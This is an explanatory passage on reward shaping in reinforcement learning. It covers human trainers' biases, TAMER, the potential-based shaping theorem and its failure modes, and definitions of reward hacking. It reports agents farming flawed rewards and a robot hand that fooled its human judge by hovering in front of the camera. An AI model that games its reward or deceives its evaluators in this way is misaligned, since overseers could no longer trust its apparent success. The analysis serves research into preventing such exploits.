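The designers of these rewards fixed a rule in advance. People who instead watch an agent and reward it as it goes have habits that suit a reward-maximising agent badly, though they might be expected to notice a loop and stop rewarding it.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and pick up, put down and use objects. The trainers could communicate with her only by using the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any time. They received $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake she could make alone afterwards. All but one of the trainers succeeded.

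On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the bias was not simply a result of her earning more praise as she improved. Some trainers said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also considered that trainers might have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

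A learner that adds up rewards can gain by prolonging this kind of training. Trainers gave about 0.77 rewards per action. If all of them had been full-sized, with 69.8% positive, Sophie would have averaged about 0.3 per action just for continuing. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.75, those rewards would be worth about 1.2 in total, little more than a single full reward. At 0.99, they would be worth about 30. The low discount factor may be part of the reason trainers succeeded despite giving mostly positive rewards, and Knox and Stone's results at low discount factors are consistent with this.

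Thomaz and colleagues also found that people used rewards to show Sophie what to do next. Trainers could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf to tell Sophie to pick it up, since she had done nothing with it that they could be praising. The learning algorithm applied the reward to what had already happened, so it could learn to value simply standing in front of the shelf.

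An agent can also exploit a person's judgement directly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, making the person judging it think it had grasped the object. The hand had no separate task reward, so this case belongs with faults in a learned substitute rather than with farming. But it shows that a person watching an agent does not always notice the exploit.

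### Should a learner add up praise?

If people's rewards are amounts to be collected, an agent that repeats the same moves to collect praise has found a flaw in how people reward. But the people may have done nothing wrong, and the agent may have misunderstood them. A trainer who approves of a move may be giving an opinion of it, based on where it leads and how the agent has been behaving, and adding up such opinions makes little sense.

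TAMER, the framework of Knox and colleagues in which human approval replaces the task reward, acts on this reading. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest predicted approval in the current state $s$, written $\hat H(s,a)$, and ignores what approval might follow later. The predictions need not have the right size. They only need to put actions in the same order as the trainer's real opinion $H$:

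$$\hat H(s,a_1) > \hat H(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2).$$

If a trainer gave the hints in the five-cell corridor, an agent that adds up future rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 would still loop beside the goal. A TAMER agent with the same feedback would compare 1 for a step forward with 0 for a step back in each cell, so it would step forward every time and reach the goal.

A TAMER agent does not look ahead, so its trainer has to judge the long-term effects of each move. Knox and colleagues suppose that people can do this, for example by criticising a checkers move that does no immediate harm but that they know will lose the game later. If the trainer misjudges a move's long-term effect, the agent cannot correct the mistake. In Tetris, a TAMER agent was clearing about 66 lines by the third game, compared with 5 for a rival learning method and none for three others that were still playing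 at random. But after 3,000 games, one of those three, a genetic algorithm, was clearing more than 586,000 lines.

It is also hard to match a trainer's feedback to the action it concerns, because people take at least about 0.3 seconds to react. When an agent acts many times a second, TAMER therefore spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each.

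If trainers use rewards to measure the worth of an action, they should give the same reward for the same action in the same situation throughout training. If they use rewards to comment on how the agent is doing, the rewards should change as the agent does. Knox and colleagues expect people to reward improvement, and so to stop praising a skill the learner has long since mastered. They cite Cobot, a software agent in an online social world, which received less feedback over time even as it learned behaviour that people preferred. In Sophie's kitchen, trainers instead gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues think the trainers did so because they realised that their feedback was working. Although the trends run in opposite directions, neither fits a fixed reward for each action. Neither study set out to compare feedback on the same action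 under different policies, which would be a more direct test.

An agent that adds up rewards can exploit a reward for improvement by repeatedly getting worse and then better. This earns nothing if trainers praise each improvement and criticise each decline equally, but it earns a net reward if they praise more than they criticise, as Sophie's trainers did. The bicycle's reward for progress had the same imbalance.

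Knox and colleagues conclude that the learner should keep human feedback separate from any reward the environment provides. If the two are added together, the agent can no longer distinguish a person's judgment of its last move from reward from the environment, and someone has to decide how many points a person's approval is worth. They also recommend giving more weight to recent feedback so that the agent can adapt when a trainer's standards change. They present these as conjectures they had not tested experimentally, and cite TAMER's success at Tetris as partial support.

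### Why a list of cases gives no failure rate

The evidence for these cases varies widely. Most readers know the soccer story through brief retellings, and the bicycle story exists in two versions. OpenAI gave an average score for its boat but didn't report the number of runs or compare the boat with an agent trained on a repaired reward. These three cases are good evidence that farming can happen, since one agent is enough to establish that, but they can't show how often it happens. The Sophie study counted the behaviour of 18 trainers under one set of instructions, with no comparison group, so it is better evidence that a positive bias exists than of why it exists. Only the Pokémon experiment isolated a reward and measured what changed.

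By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of agents exploiting their objectives, from existing lists and from contributions by other researchers. These cases can't be turned into a rate, because nobody counts how many reward functions people have tried. Designers have no reason to submit shaping that works to a list of failures, and they may never mention a bad reward they fixed in an afternoon. Lists also favour behaviour that looks funny on video, such as a boat on fire. An agent that takes a slightly longer route to collect some bonuses may go unnoticed.

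Even a careful count of cases would describe only the agents that researchers had at the time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote that reward hacking, their broader term for exploiting gaps in a reward function, had been widely observed but not systematically studied. They built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities, including network size and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse on the measure the designers cared about, so a reward that looked safe with a weak agent could fail with a stronger one.

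## Which auxiliary rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer would like a guarantee that shaping won't mislead the agent, however capable the agent is. Ng and colleagues proved one in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, to express how promising the state is, and rewards the agent for changes in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

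Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. Adding a reward $F$ of this form to any task reward $R$, in any environment, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This property, called policy invariance, holds even if the potentials $\Phi$ are chosen at random.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that auxiliary rewards of any other form have no general guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged. Some course notes, also titled *Reward Shaping*, credit the half of the theorem that provides this guarantee to earlier work by Porteus (1975).

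### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ Its discounted auxiliary rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. The same happens with $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and every later term. After $T$ steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

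$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Over an infinite run, the agent therefore collects exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$ in auxiliary reward whatever route it takes, and it can't change this total because it can't choose its starting state.

Write $V^\pi_R(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ under the reward $R$. Averaging over everything that might happen gives

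$$V^\pi_{R+F}(s) = V^\pi_R(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Every policy's value from $s$ shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their values stay the same. A policy whose value is 0.5 below the best under $R + F$ is also 0.5 below the best under $R$. This matters because real agents rarely find an optimal policy.

Ng and colleagues proved the same result using the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides turns the equation for $R$ into the equation for $R + F$. The value of every action in state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same. When $\gamma = 1$, the proof also requires that every episode eventually ends and that the potential is zero at the end.

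### The corridor again

In the five-cell corridor, a reward of 1 for every step forward made looping worth far more than finishing. Suppose the designer instead sets $\Phi$ equal to the cell number, except at the goal in cell 4, where $\Phi = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the auxiliary rewards change as follows.

| Step | Original hint | Potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
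| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 to 4, the goal | 1 | −3 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −1.01 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −1.02 |

An agent that goes back and forth between cells 0 and 1 gains 0.99 and then loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99, and the loop returns 0 instead of 50.3. The direct walk gains 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, then loses 3 on entering the goal, and these also sum to 0 after discounting. The walk therefore returns only the task reward of 10, which is about 9.7 when discounted over three steps.

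The agent still does better by reaching the goal, despite the penalty of 3 there. From cell 3, finishing is worth $10 - 3 = 7$, while going back and forth forever is worth $-3$. The difference is 10, the same as under the task reward alone.

The designer also doesn't have to balance the size of the hint against the goal reward. If every potential is multiplied by 1,000, each step forward is worth about 1,000, but the direct walk still scores 9.7 more than the loop.

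Single steps in a loop can still earn positive auxiliary rewards. An agent going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 earns 0.97 on every step forward, so frequent positive auxiliary rewards in a training log don't show that an agent is farming. Even a full lap can earn a positive total if the potentials are negative. If $\Phi$ is the cell number minus 4, the potentials run from −4 at the start to 0 at the goal, and a lap between cells 0 and 1 earns about 0.08. The agent still gains nothing by looping. Whatever it does from cell 0, its discounted auxiliary rewards total 4, and each lap postpones the rest by two steps, which reduces their value by the same 0.08. Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle yields a net benefit from this kind of shaping. With negative potentials, that is true only compared with the agent's alternatives.

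No potential function could produce the bicycle agent's one-sided reward for progress, because the potential at the same place would have to be higher each time the agent circled back to it.

### What about other auxiliary rewards?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For every $F$ that is not potential-based, there are some dynamics and some task reward, which can depend on $F$, for which adding $F$ gives the agent a best policy that is not optimal for the task. Such an $F$ may still leave the best policy unchanged in other tasks, including the one a designer has in mind.

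To see how such a counterexample works, take a state $e$ in which the episode ends, with $\Phi(e) = 0$. If $F$ were potential-based, a direct step from $s$ to $e$ would earn $-\Phi(s)$. The potential of every state would therefore have to be $\Phi(s) = -F(s,e)$. Substituting this into the formula for a step from $s$ to another state $s'$ gives

$$F(s,s') + \gamma F(s',e) = F(s,e).$$

In words, leaving through $s'$ must earn exactly as much auxiliary reward as leaving directly. If $F$ is not potential-based, this fails for some pair of states. (Otherwise $F$ must reward two actions differently for making the same move, and a similar construction works.)

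Suppose that going through $s'$ earns $\delta$ more from $F$ than leaving directly. Suppose also that the agent starts in $s$, can take either route, and gets a task reward of $\delta/2$ for leaving directly and nothing for the detour. Leaving directly is better by $\delta/2$ under the task reward, but adding $F$ makes the detour better by $\delta/2$. If $F$ is larger for the direct exit instead, the same construction works with the task reward on the first step of the detour.

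Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for passing a checkpoint, in a building where leaving straight away is worth 0.5 more than going to the checkpoint first. The agent will go to the checkpoint, because the reward is larger than the 0.5 it loses by leaving late. In a building where every route to the exit passes the checkpoint once and the agent can't go back, the same reward doesn't change which route is best, because every route earns it.

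Ng and colleagues' proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might lead to any other. Designers usually know more, for instance that an agent in a grid world can't jump from one corner to another. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this kind of knowledge often doesn't make other auxiliary rewards safe. Suppose the designer knows which moves are possible in principle but not where the walls are or how often a move fails. Potential-based rewards are still the only ones that leave the best policy unchanged for every task reward, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that can follow the current one. The proof covers bounded rewards and discount factors below 1.

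A designer who knows both the dynamics and the task has much more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies in one given environment. Applied to shaping, their condition is that some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

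$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R+F)(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R$. The function $\Psi$ plays the part of a new value for each state. Optimal actions must achieve that value, and every other action must fall short of it, by any amount. A designer could therefore fine the agent 1 for one mistake and 1,000 for another. The trouble is that checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent.

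Still, many rewards leave the best policy unchanged even though no one has checked that they do. The original corridor hints are not potential-based, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ walking to the goal remains the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method that converts other auxiliary rewards into forms that preserve the optimal policies, including some that no potential can express. This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues. Under that theorem, no reward that isn't potential-based is safe in every environment, so the method has to produce different rewards for different environments.

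### Choosing a potential

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer can focus on finding a useful one. Ng and colleagues suggested using an approximation of $V^*(s)$, the return that an optimal policy earns from each state. If $\Phi$ equals $V^*$ exactly, the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is zero. The expected shaped reward for one step is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts optimally. In the corridor, $V^*$ is about 9.70, 9.80, 9.90 and 10 in cells 0 to 3. With these values as potentials, a step forward earns a shaped reward of 0 and a step back from cell 1 earns about −0.2.

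Nobody knows $V^*$ before solving the task, but a rough estimate may be easy to write down. Ng and colleagues tested this in a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step cost 1, with no discounting. Heading for the goal gains about 0.8 squares per step on average, so they estimated the value of a state as

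$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8},$$

counting distance in horizontal and vertical moves. Getting one square closer raises this potential by 1.25. After the step cost the agent is left with 0.25, while a move in the wrong direction costs it 2.25. An agent that keeps heading for the goal gains 1 per step from shaping on average, which exactly offsets the cost of the step. Ng and colleagues also tried half this potential, to see how shaping would work with a poorer estimate.

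In a second grid the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential counted subgoals:

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 allows for an agent that is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. If $t$ is a constant 20, the potential starts at −18, rises by 4 with each flag and by a final 2 at the goal. The agent gets nothing for moving between flags, so this potential is less informative than a distance, but the designer doesn't have to work out how far apart the flags are. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate for this grid. They report that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

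Rewards for subgoals are a common cause of farming, and this version shows how the potential prevents it. If the agent could put a flag down and pick it up again, it would lose 4 each time it put the flag down. With a plain reward of 4 for each pickup, the agent could keep collecting reward by repeating the two actions.

### What shaping adds for the learner

Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, so it can only help while the agent is still learning. Wiewiora showed exactly how it helps for one common class of algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the future reward the agent will get by taking that action in that state. After each step, it moves the entry a fraction of the way toward a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the next state. The difference between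 the target and the current entry is called the error term.

Compare two learners. One receives potential-based rewards. The other doesn't, but $\Phi(s)$ has been added in advance to each of its starting entries for state $s$. When the shaped learner receives a task reward $r$, its error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The other learner's entries are higher by $\Phi$, so its error is

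$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

Because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount, so the tables still differ by exactly $\Phi$, and the same argument applies to the next step.

The proof assumes that both learners use the same learning rate and have the same experiences. For their experiences to stay the same, apart from chance, both must also choose actions using only the differences between the entries for a state. Most standard rules do this, including always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and choosing actions with probabilities that depend on the differences between their values. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa and other related algorithms.

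For a learner of this kind, potential-based shaping provides only a starting guess. Policy invariance is then less surprising, because an algorithm that reaches the right values from any starting table will reach them from this one. If the guess makes a loop look too attractive, experience lowers the estimate each time the agent goes round. But the original corridor hints give reward again on every lap, so the estimate stays high.

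A bad guess can slow learning a lot. Suppose the designer of the corridor gets the sign wrong and sets $\Phi$ to minus the cell number. Stepping forward from the start now earns −0.99, and stepping back to it earns 1. Walking to the goal is still the best policy, but an agent that hasn't found the goal yet will tend to stay near the start. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If the starting values are too low, the number of steps needed to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, it grows only polynomially. A designer who is unsure of the value of a state therefore has some reason to guess high.

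For small problems, Wiewiora advises filling in the table with $\Phi$ and leaving the rewards alone. Problems with continuous states have no such table. Shaping may have an advantage there, because the designer can use any function as $\Phi$, including one that the agent's representation of states could not express.

### Slopes and curls

The word "potential" comes from physics. A hiker who returns to her starting point has no net change in height, whichever path she takes. Jenner and colleagues formalized this comparison by treating states as points and possible moves as arrows between them. They define the gradient of $\Phi$ on an arrow as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. A potential-based reward is a gradient, like the slope of a hillside, except that the discount factor makes each later height count a little less.

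Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state earn the same discounted total. The gradient of a bounded potential is conservative because its discounted sum telescopes. They proved the converse, that every conservative reward is the gradient of some bounded potential.

One can test whether a reward is conservative by comparing short routes. Jenner and colleagues take two two-step routes with the same start and end, and define the curl as the difference between their discounted rewards. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also stand still, which earns nothing under the original hints. Starting in cell 0, it can go forward and back for a reward of 1 or stand still twice for 0, so the curl is 1. Under the potential-based hints, both routes earn 0. From cell 3, going back and forward earns about −0.06 under those hints, and so does standing still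 twice, because each step spent standing still at a potential of 3 earns −0.03.

Every conservative reward has zero curl everywhere. The converse holds if any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that bring the agent to a common state. A nonzero curl rules out a potential, but it doesn't show that an agent will farm the reward, since the task reward may outweigh it. The curl can also be small even when farming earns a lot. If the agent can't stand still, the two-step comparisons in the corridor are between going forward and then back, which earns 1, and going back and then forward, which earns 0.99. Looping forever is worth about 50, but the curl is only 0.01 because both routes are part of a loop that earns reward.

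Jenner and colleagues also proved that, on a finite set of states, any reward splits into a gradient and a remainder with no divergence, meaning that at each state the (suitably weighted) rewards on outgoing arrows balance the discounted rewards on incoming arrows. A designer who doubts $F$ can ignore its gradient part, since only the remainder can change the best policy.

### Keeping the whole ranking

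Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, which is more than policy invariance requires. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and Abate on what else does so in a given environment. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if a combination of these changes turns one into the other:

- potential-based shaping;
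- multiplication by a positive constant;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

For example, suppose a step on ice succeeds 80% of the time. An auxiliary reward that adds 1 when the step succeeds and subtracts 4 when the agent slips changes the average reward by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$. The agent can't choose whether it slips, so it can't exploit the auxiliary reward.

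If adding an auxiliary reward $F$ to the task reward $R$ leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, then $F$ must be the sum of a multiple of $R$, a potential-based reward, and a term that averages zero for every action. Only the potential-based reward can guide the agent before its first success, because a multiple of $R$ gives no guidance where $R$ is zero, and the term that averages zero favours no action over another.

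If $F$ has some other form, it changes the ranking of policies somewhere, though it may only break a tie. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when the change must include a reversal. They call two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that $R_1$ and $R_2$ rank in opposite orders, with no ties. Farming involves the same kind of reversal between $R$ and $R + F$, but this definition doesn't require an agent to have settled on the policy that does the task worse.

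They proved that if the set includes all policies that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Changing the policy changes these visit counts, which are the same for both rewards. Unless the rewards meet one of the two conditions, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds when the set is limited to policies close to the best or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

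Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room is worth 1, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for the attic because it is hard to reach. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, the bonus doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. It only breaks ties, such as the one between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the bedroom. A bonus above 1 would reverse a ranking, because cleaning only the attic would then score higher than cleaning both other rooms.

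If the robot can also clean a room on only some days, even the small bonus reverses the ranking of some policies. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 for the task and 1.5 with the bonus. Cleaning the bedroom every day and the kitchen one day in ten is worth 1.1 under both rewards. The attic policy is therefore better under the shaped reward but worse under the task reward, which makes the two rewards hackable. Yet cleaning all three rooms every day remains the best policy under both, whatever the size of the bonus.

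The deterministic version of this robot has only eight policies, and Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies, some reward ranks them differently from the original without being trivial or hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, if a set has only two policies and one is better under $R_1$, any $R_2$ that distinguishes them must either agree with $R_1$ or reverse it.

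Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no agent would ever reach as much as any others. They suggest ignoring pairs whose true returns are nearly equal, or weighting each pair by how likely training is to produce it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only the best policy for a repaired reward with a reference policy. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, but a designer who cares only about the best policy can also use some hackable rewards.

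## When does the potential-based guarantee fail?

Ng and colleagues' guarantee depends on the agent gaining a state's potential on arrival and giving it back on leaving, so that the two cancel. The cancellation fails if the designer leaves out the discount factor, assigns a nonzero potential to the end of an episode, or changes a state's potential between the agent's arrival and departure. Shaping that gives advice about actions needs an extra correction, and the guarantee covers less when there are several agents. Even when the guarantee holds in full, it applies only to the best policy, which an agent may not find before training stops.

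### Leaving out the discount factor

The obvious way to reward a change in potential is $F = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. This matches the correct formula when $\gamma = 1$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, it pays slightly too much on every step:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is the correct reward, which adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ over an infinite run. The total is therefore

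$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The second term depends on the agent's route. It is a payment for every step spent in a promising state.

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor can stand still, and the potentials are again the cell numbers, with 0 at the goal. Under the faulty formula, standing still in cell 3 earns $3 - 3 = 0$ however long the agent stays, while entering the goal earns the goal reward minus 3. The agent therefore finishes only if the goal reward is more than 3, at any discount factor below 1. Under the correct formula with $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still earns $-0.03$ a step, for a discounted total of $-3$ if the agent never leaves, so the agent finishes if the goal reward is above 0.

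With a goal reward of 10, the mistake does no harm here, but the designer again has to balance the hint against the goal reward. If the designer multiplies the potentials by four to strengthen the hint, cell 3 has a potential of 12 and the agent will wait there forever.

Negative potentials turn the reward for lingering into a penalty. Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the distance to a goal that is 100 steps away and gives a reward of 10. A crash one step away gives a penalty of 3 and ends the episode. Both endings have a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the faulty formula, the return is $100 - 3 = 97$ for crashing and about 67 for walking to the goal. With the correct formula, it is 97 for crashing and 103.7 for walking.

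*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the undiscounted difference as an example of a reward that a designer would have to tune to each environment's transition probabilities. The same problem arises if the discount factor in the shaping formula differs from the agent's. With 0.95 in the formula and 0.99 in the agent, the agent loses 0.15 a step by standing in cell 3, or 15 in total. It would then enter the goal even if doing so reduced its task reward by nearly 12.

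### Where the episode ends

After $T$ steps, correctly discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term vanishes over an infinite run, but it remains if the episode stops at step $T$. Grześ pointed out that the agent can influence this term because its actions determine where the episode ends. If the final state has a positive potential, the agent gets extra reward for ending there.

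Suppose a delivery robot can end its round at the front desk, which is worth 8, or at the correct office, which is worth 10. Both are one step away. The designer gives the office a potential of 0 and the desk a potential of 3, because most deliveries go somewhere near the desk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ending at the desk now earns $8 + 2.97 = 10.97$, so the robot leaves the parcel there. Setting both potentials to 0 restores the original values of 8 and 10, and the robot chooses the office.

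In Grześ's example, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent chooses the exit with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above $10/99$, or about 0.1.

In earlier work, Grześ suggested withholding the shaping reward on the last step. This only moves the problem back by one step, since the agent then keeps the potential of the last state before the exit. If the states before the two exits have different potentials, the agent still has a reason to prefer one exit. The reliable rule is to set $\Phi = 0$ wherever the episode stops and give the shaping reward as usual, including the large negative reward this often produces on the last step.

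Giving every exit the same non-zero potential also works if $\gamma = 1$ and the agent always reaches an exit. With discounting, a positive potential favours nearer exits. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, an exit worth 8 that is 30 steps away has a discounted value of about 6.0, so it is better than an exit worth 5 that is one step away. But if both exits have a potential of 10, the near one brings 14.9 and the far one 13.4.

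Designers can easily overlook episode endings caused by time limits. If training stops every episode after 20 steps, an agent that waits in cell 3 of the corridor keeps its potential of 3, or about 2.5 after discounting. It will finish only if the goal reward is more than about 2.5. Under Grześ's rule, the potential must also be 0 in whatever state the agent occupies when time runs out, although the same state can have its usual potential at any other time.

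Some learners need an exception when an episode stops at a time limit. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the learner may add its own estimate of the reward the agent would have received by continuing from the last state. That state should then keep its potential, because the learner treats the episode as continuing. Setting the potential to 0 would subtract it twice, since the learner's estimate already includes that subtraction.

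Some planning methods can make good use of the prize for ending. R-max, for example, builds a model of its environment and assumes that anything it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible value, which sends the agent to unfamiliar places. Each route in the model stops at the first unknown state, so a potential there acts as a prize. Grześ showed that potentials on known states don't affect where R-max explores, while higher potentials on some unknown states make it explore those first. Its value estimates stay optimistic as long as the unknown states' potentials are not negative and the real endings have potential 0. The prize is temporary because R-max stops treating a state as unknown once it has enough samples from that state.

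### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to improve the potentials as the agent learns, for example by basing them on its latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each potential carries the time of the visit:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t).$$

Here $t$ is the time the agent arrived in $s$, and $t'$ is the time it arrives in $s'$. Suppose the agent enters cell 3 when the cell's potential is 3, and the designer lowers the potential to 1 before the agent leaves. The agent must still give back 3. If it gives back only 1, it keeps 2. If the potential then rises back to 3 while the agent is away, the agent can return and collect the difference again.

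With the correct pairing, the terms cancel as before. From state $s$ at time $t$, every action's value falls by $\Phi(s,t)$, so the best action stays the same. The potentials must remain bounded, and the rule about endings still applies.

Devlin and Kudenko found that agents could learn the shortest route through a maze while the potentials kept changing, contrary to the view they cite from Laud's doctoral thesis that the potentials must converge before the agent can. The shortest route took 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gave 100. For one group of agents, the program gave a cell a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time an agent entered it. For a second group, the upper limit was the cell's distance from the goal, which on average encouraged agents to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, both groups learned the 41-step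 route, although they took longer to learn it than agents without shaping.

A designer can replace a fixed potential with starting guesses in the agent's value table, but can't do this with a potential that changes, because the starting values can't include later changes. Resetting the table at each change would erase everything the agent had learned.

Changing potentials cause a further complication for learners that keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they learn repeatedly. When the potentials change, the shaping rewards in the buffer are out of date. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of rescoring them. Suppose the buffer holds steps between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor from when the potentials were 2 and 3, and the designer has since doubled them to 4 and 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the stored steps would have these rewards:

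| Stored step | Original score | Only the arrival potential updated | Both potentials updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.97 | 3.94 | 1.94 |
| 3 to 2 | −1.02 | 0.96 | −2.04 |
| Round trip from cell 2, discounted | −0.04 | 4.89 | −0.08 |

Updating only the arrival potential creates a cycle with positive total shaping reward in the agent's replay buffer, even though no such cycle existed when the agent took the steps. Updating both the departure and arrival potentials gives the ordinary formula for a fixed potential, so the guarantee applies to the rescored buffer. But each rescoring slightly changes the agent's learning problem, and Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem doesn't cover how well a learner adapts to these changes.

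In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a vision language model pairs of images from a robot task and ask which image is closer to the goal. A second model learns a potential from the answers. After each round of training for this second model, they recalculate both potentials in every shaping reward in the buffer. They also explicitly set the potential to 0 in terminal states, since a learned function would be unlikely to produce zeros there by itself.

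### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions. In their look-ahead advice, the auxiliary reward is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. (Look-back advice uses the previous state and action instead of the next ones.) The rewards still cancel along the route, but what remains is $-\Phi(s,a)$, and the agent chooses $a$.

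Suppose the best action in a state is worth 5 and another is worth 4, and the designer gives them potentials of 2 and 0. Shaping subtracts each action's potential from its value, leaving 3 and 4, so an agent that takes the higher value will choose the wrong action even though the designer's advice was correct. The agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it compares actions, which restores the values to 5 and 4. At the start of training, when the agent's estimates are all 0, the same addition makes it try the recommended action first.

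This still requires advice in the form of a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, claimed to have a way of using any reward with the same guarantee. Their method takes an arbitrary advice reward $R^{\text{adv}}$ and learns a potential for it alongside the agent's own values. After each step, it changes $\Phi(s,a)$ by a fraction of

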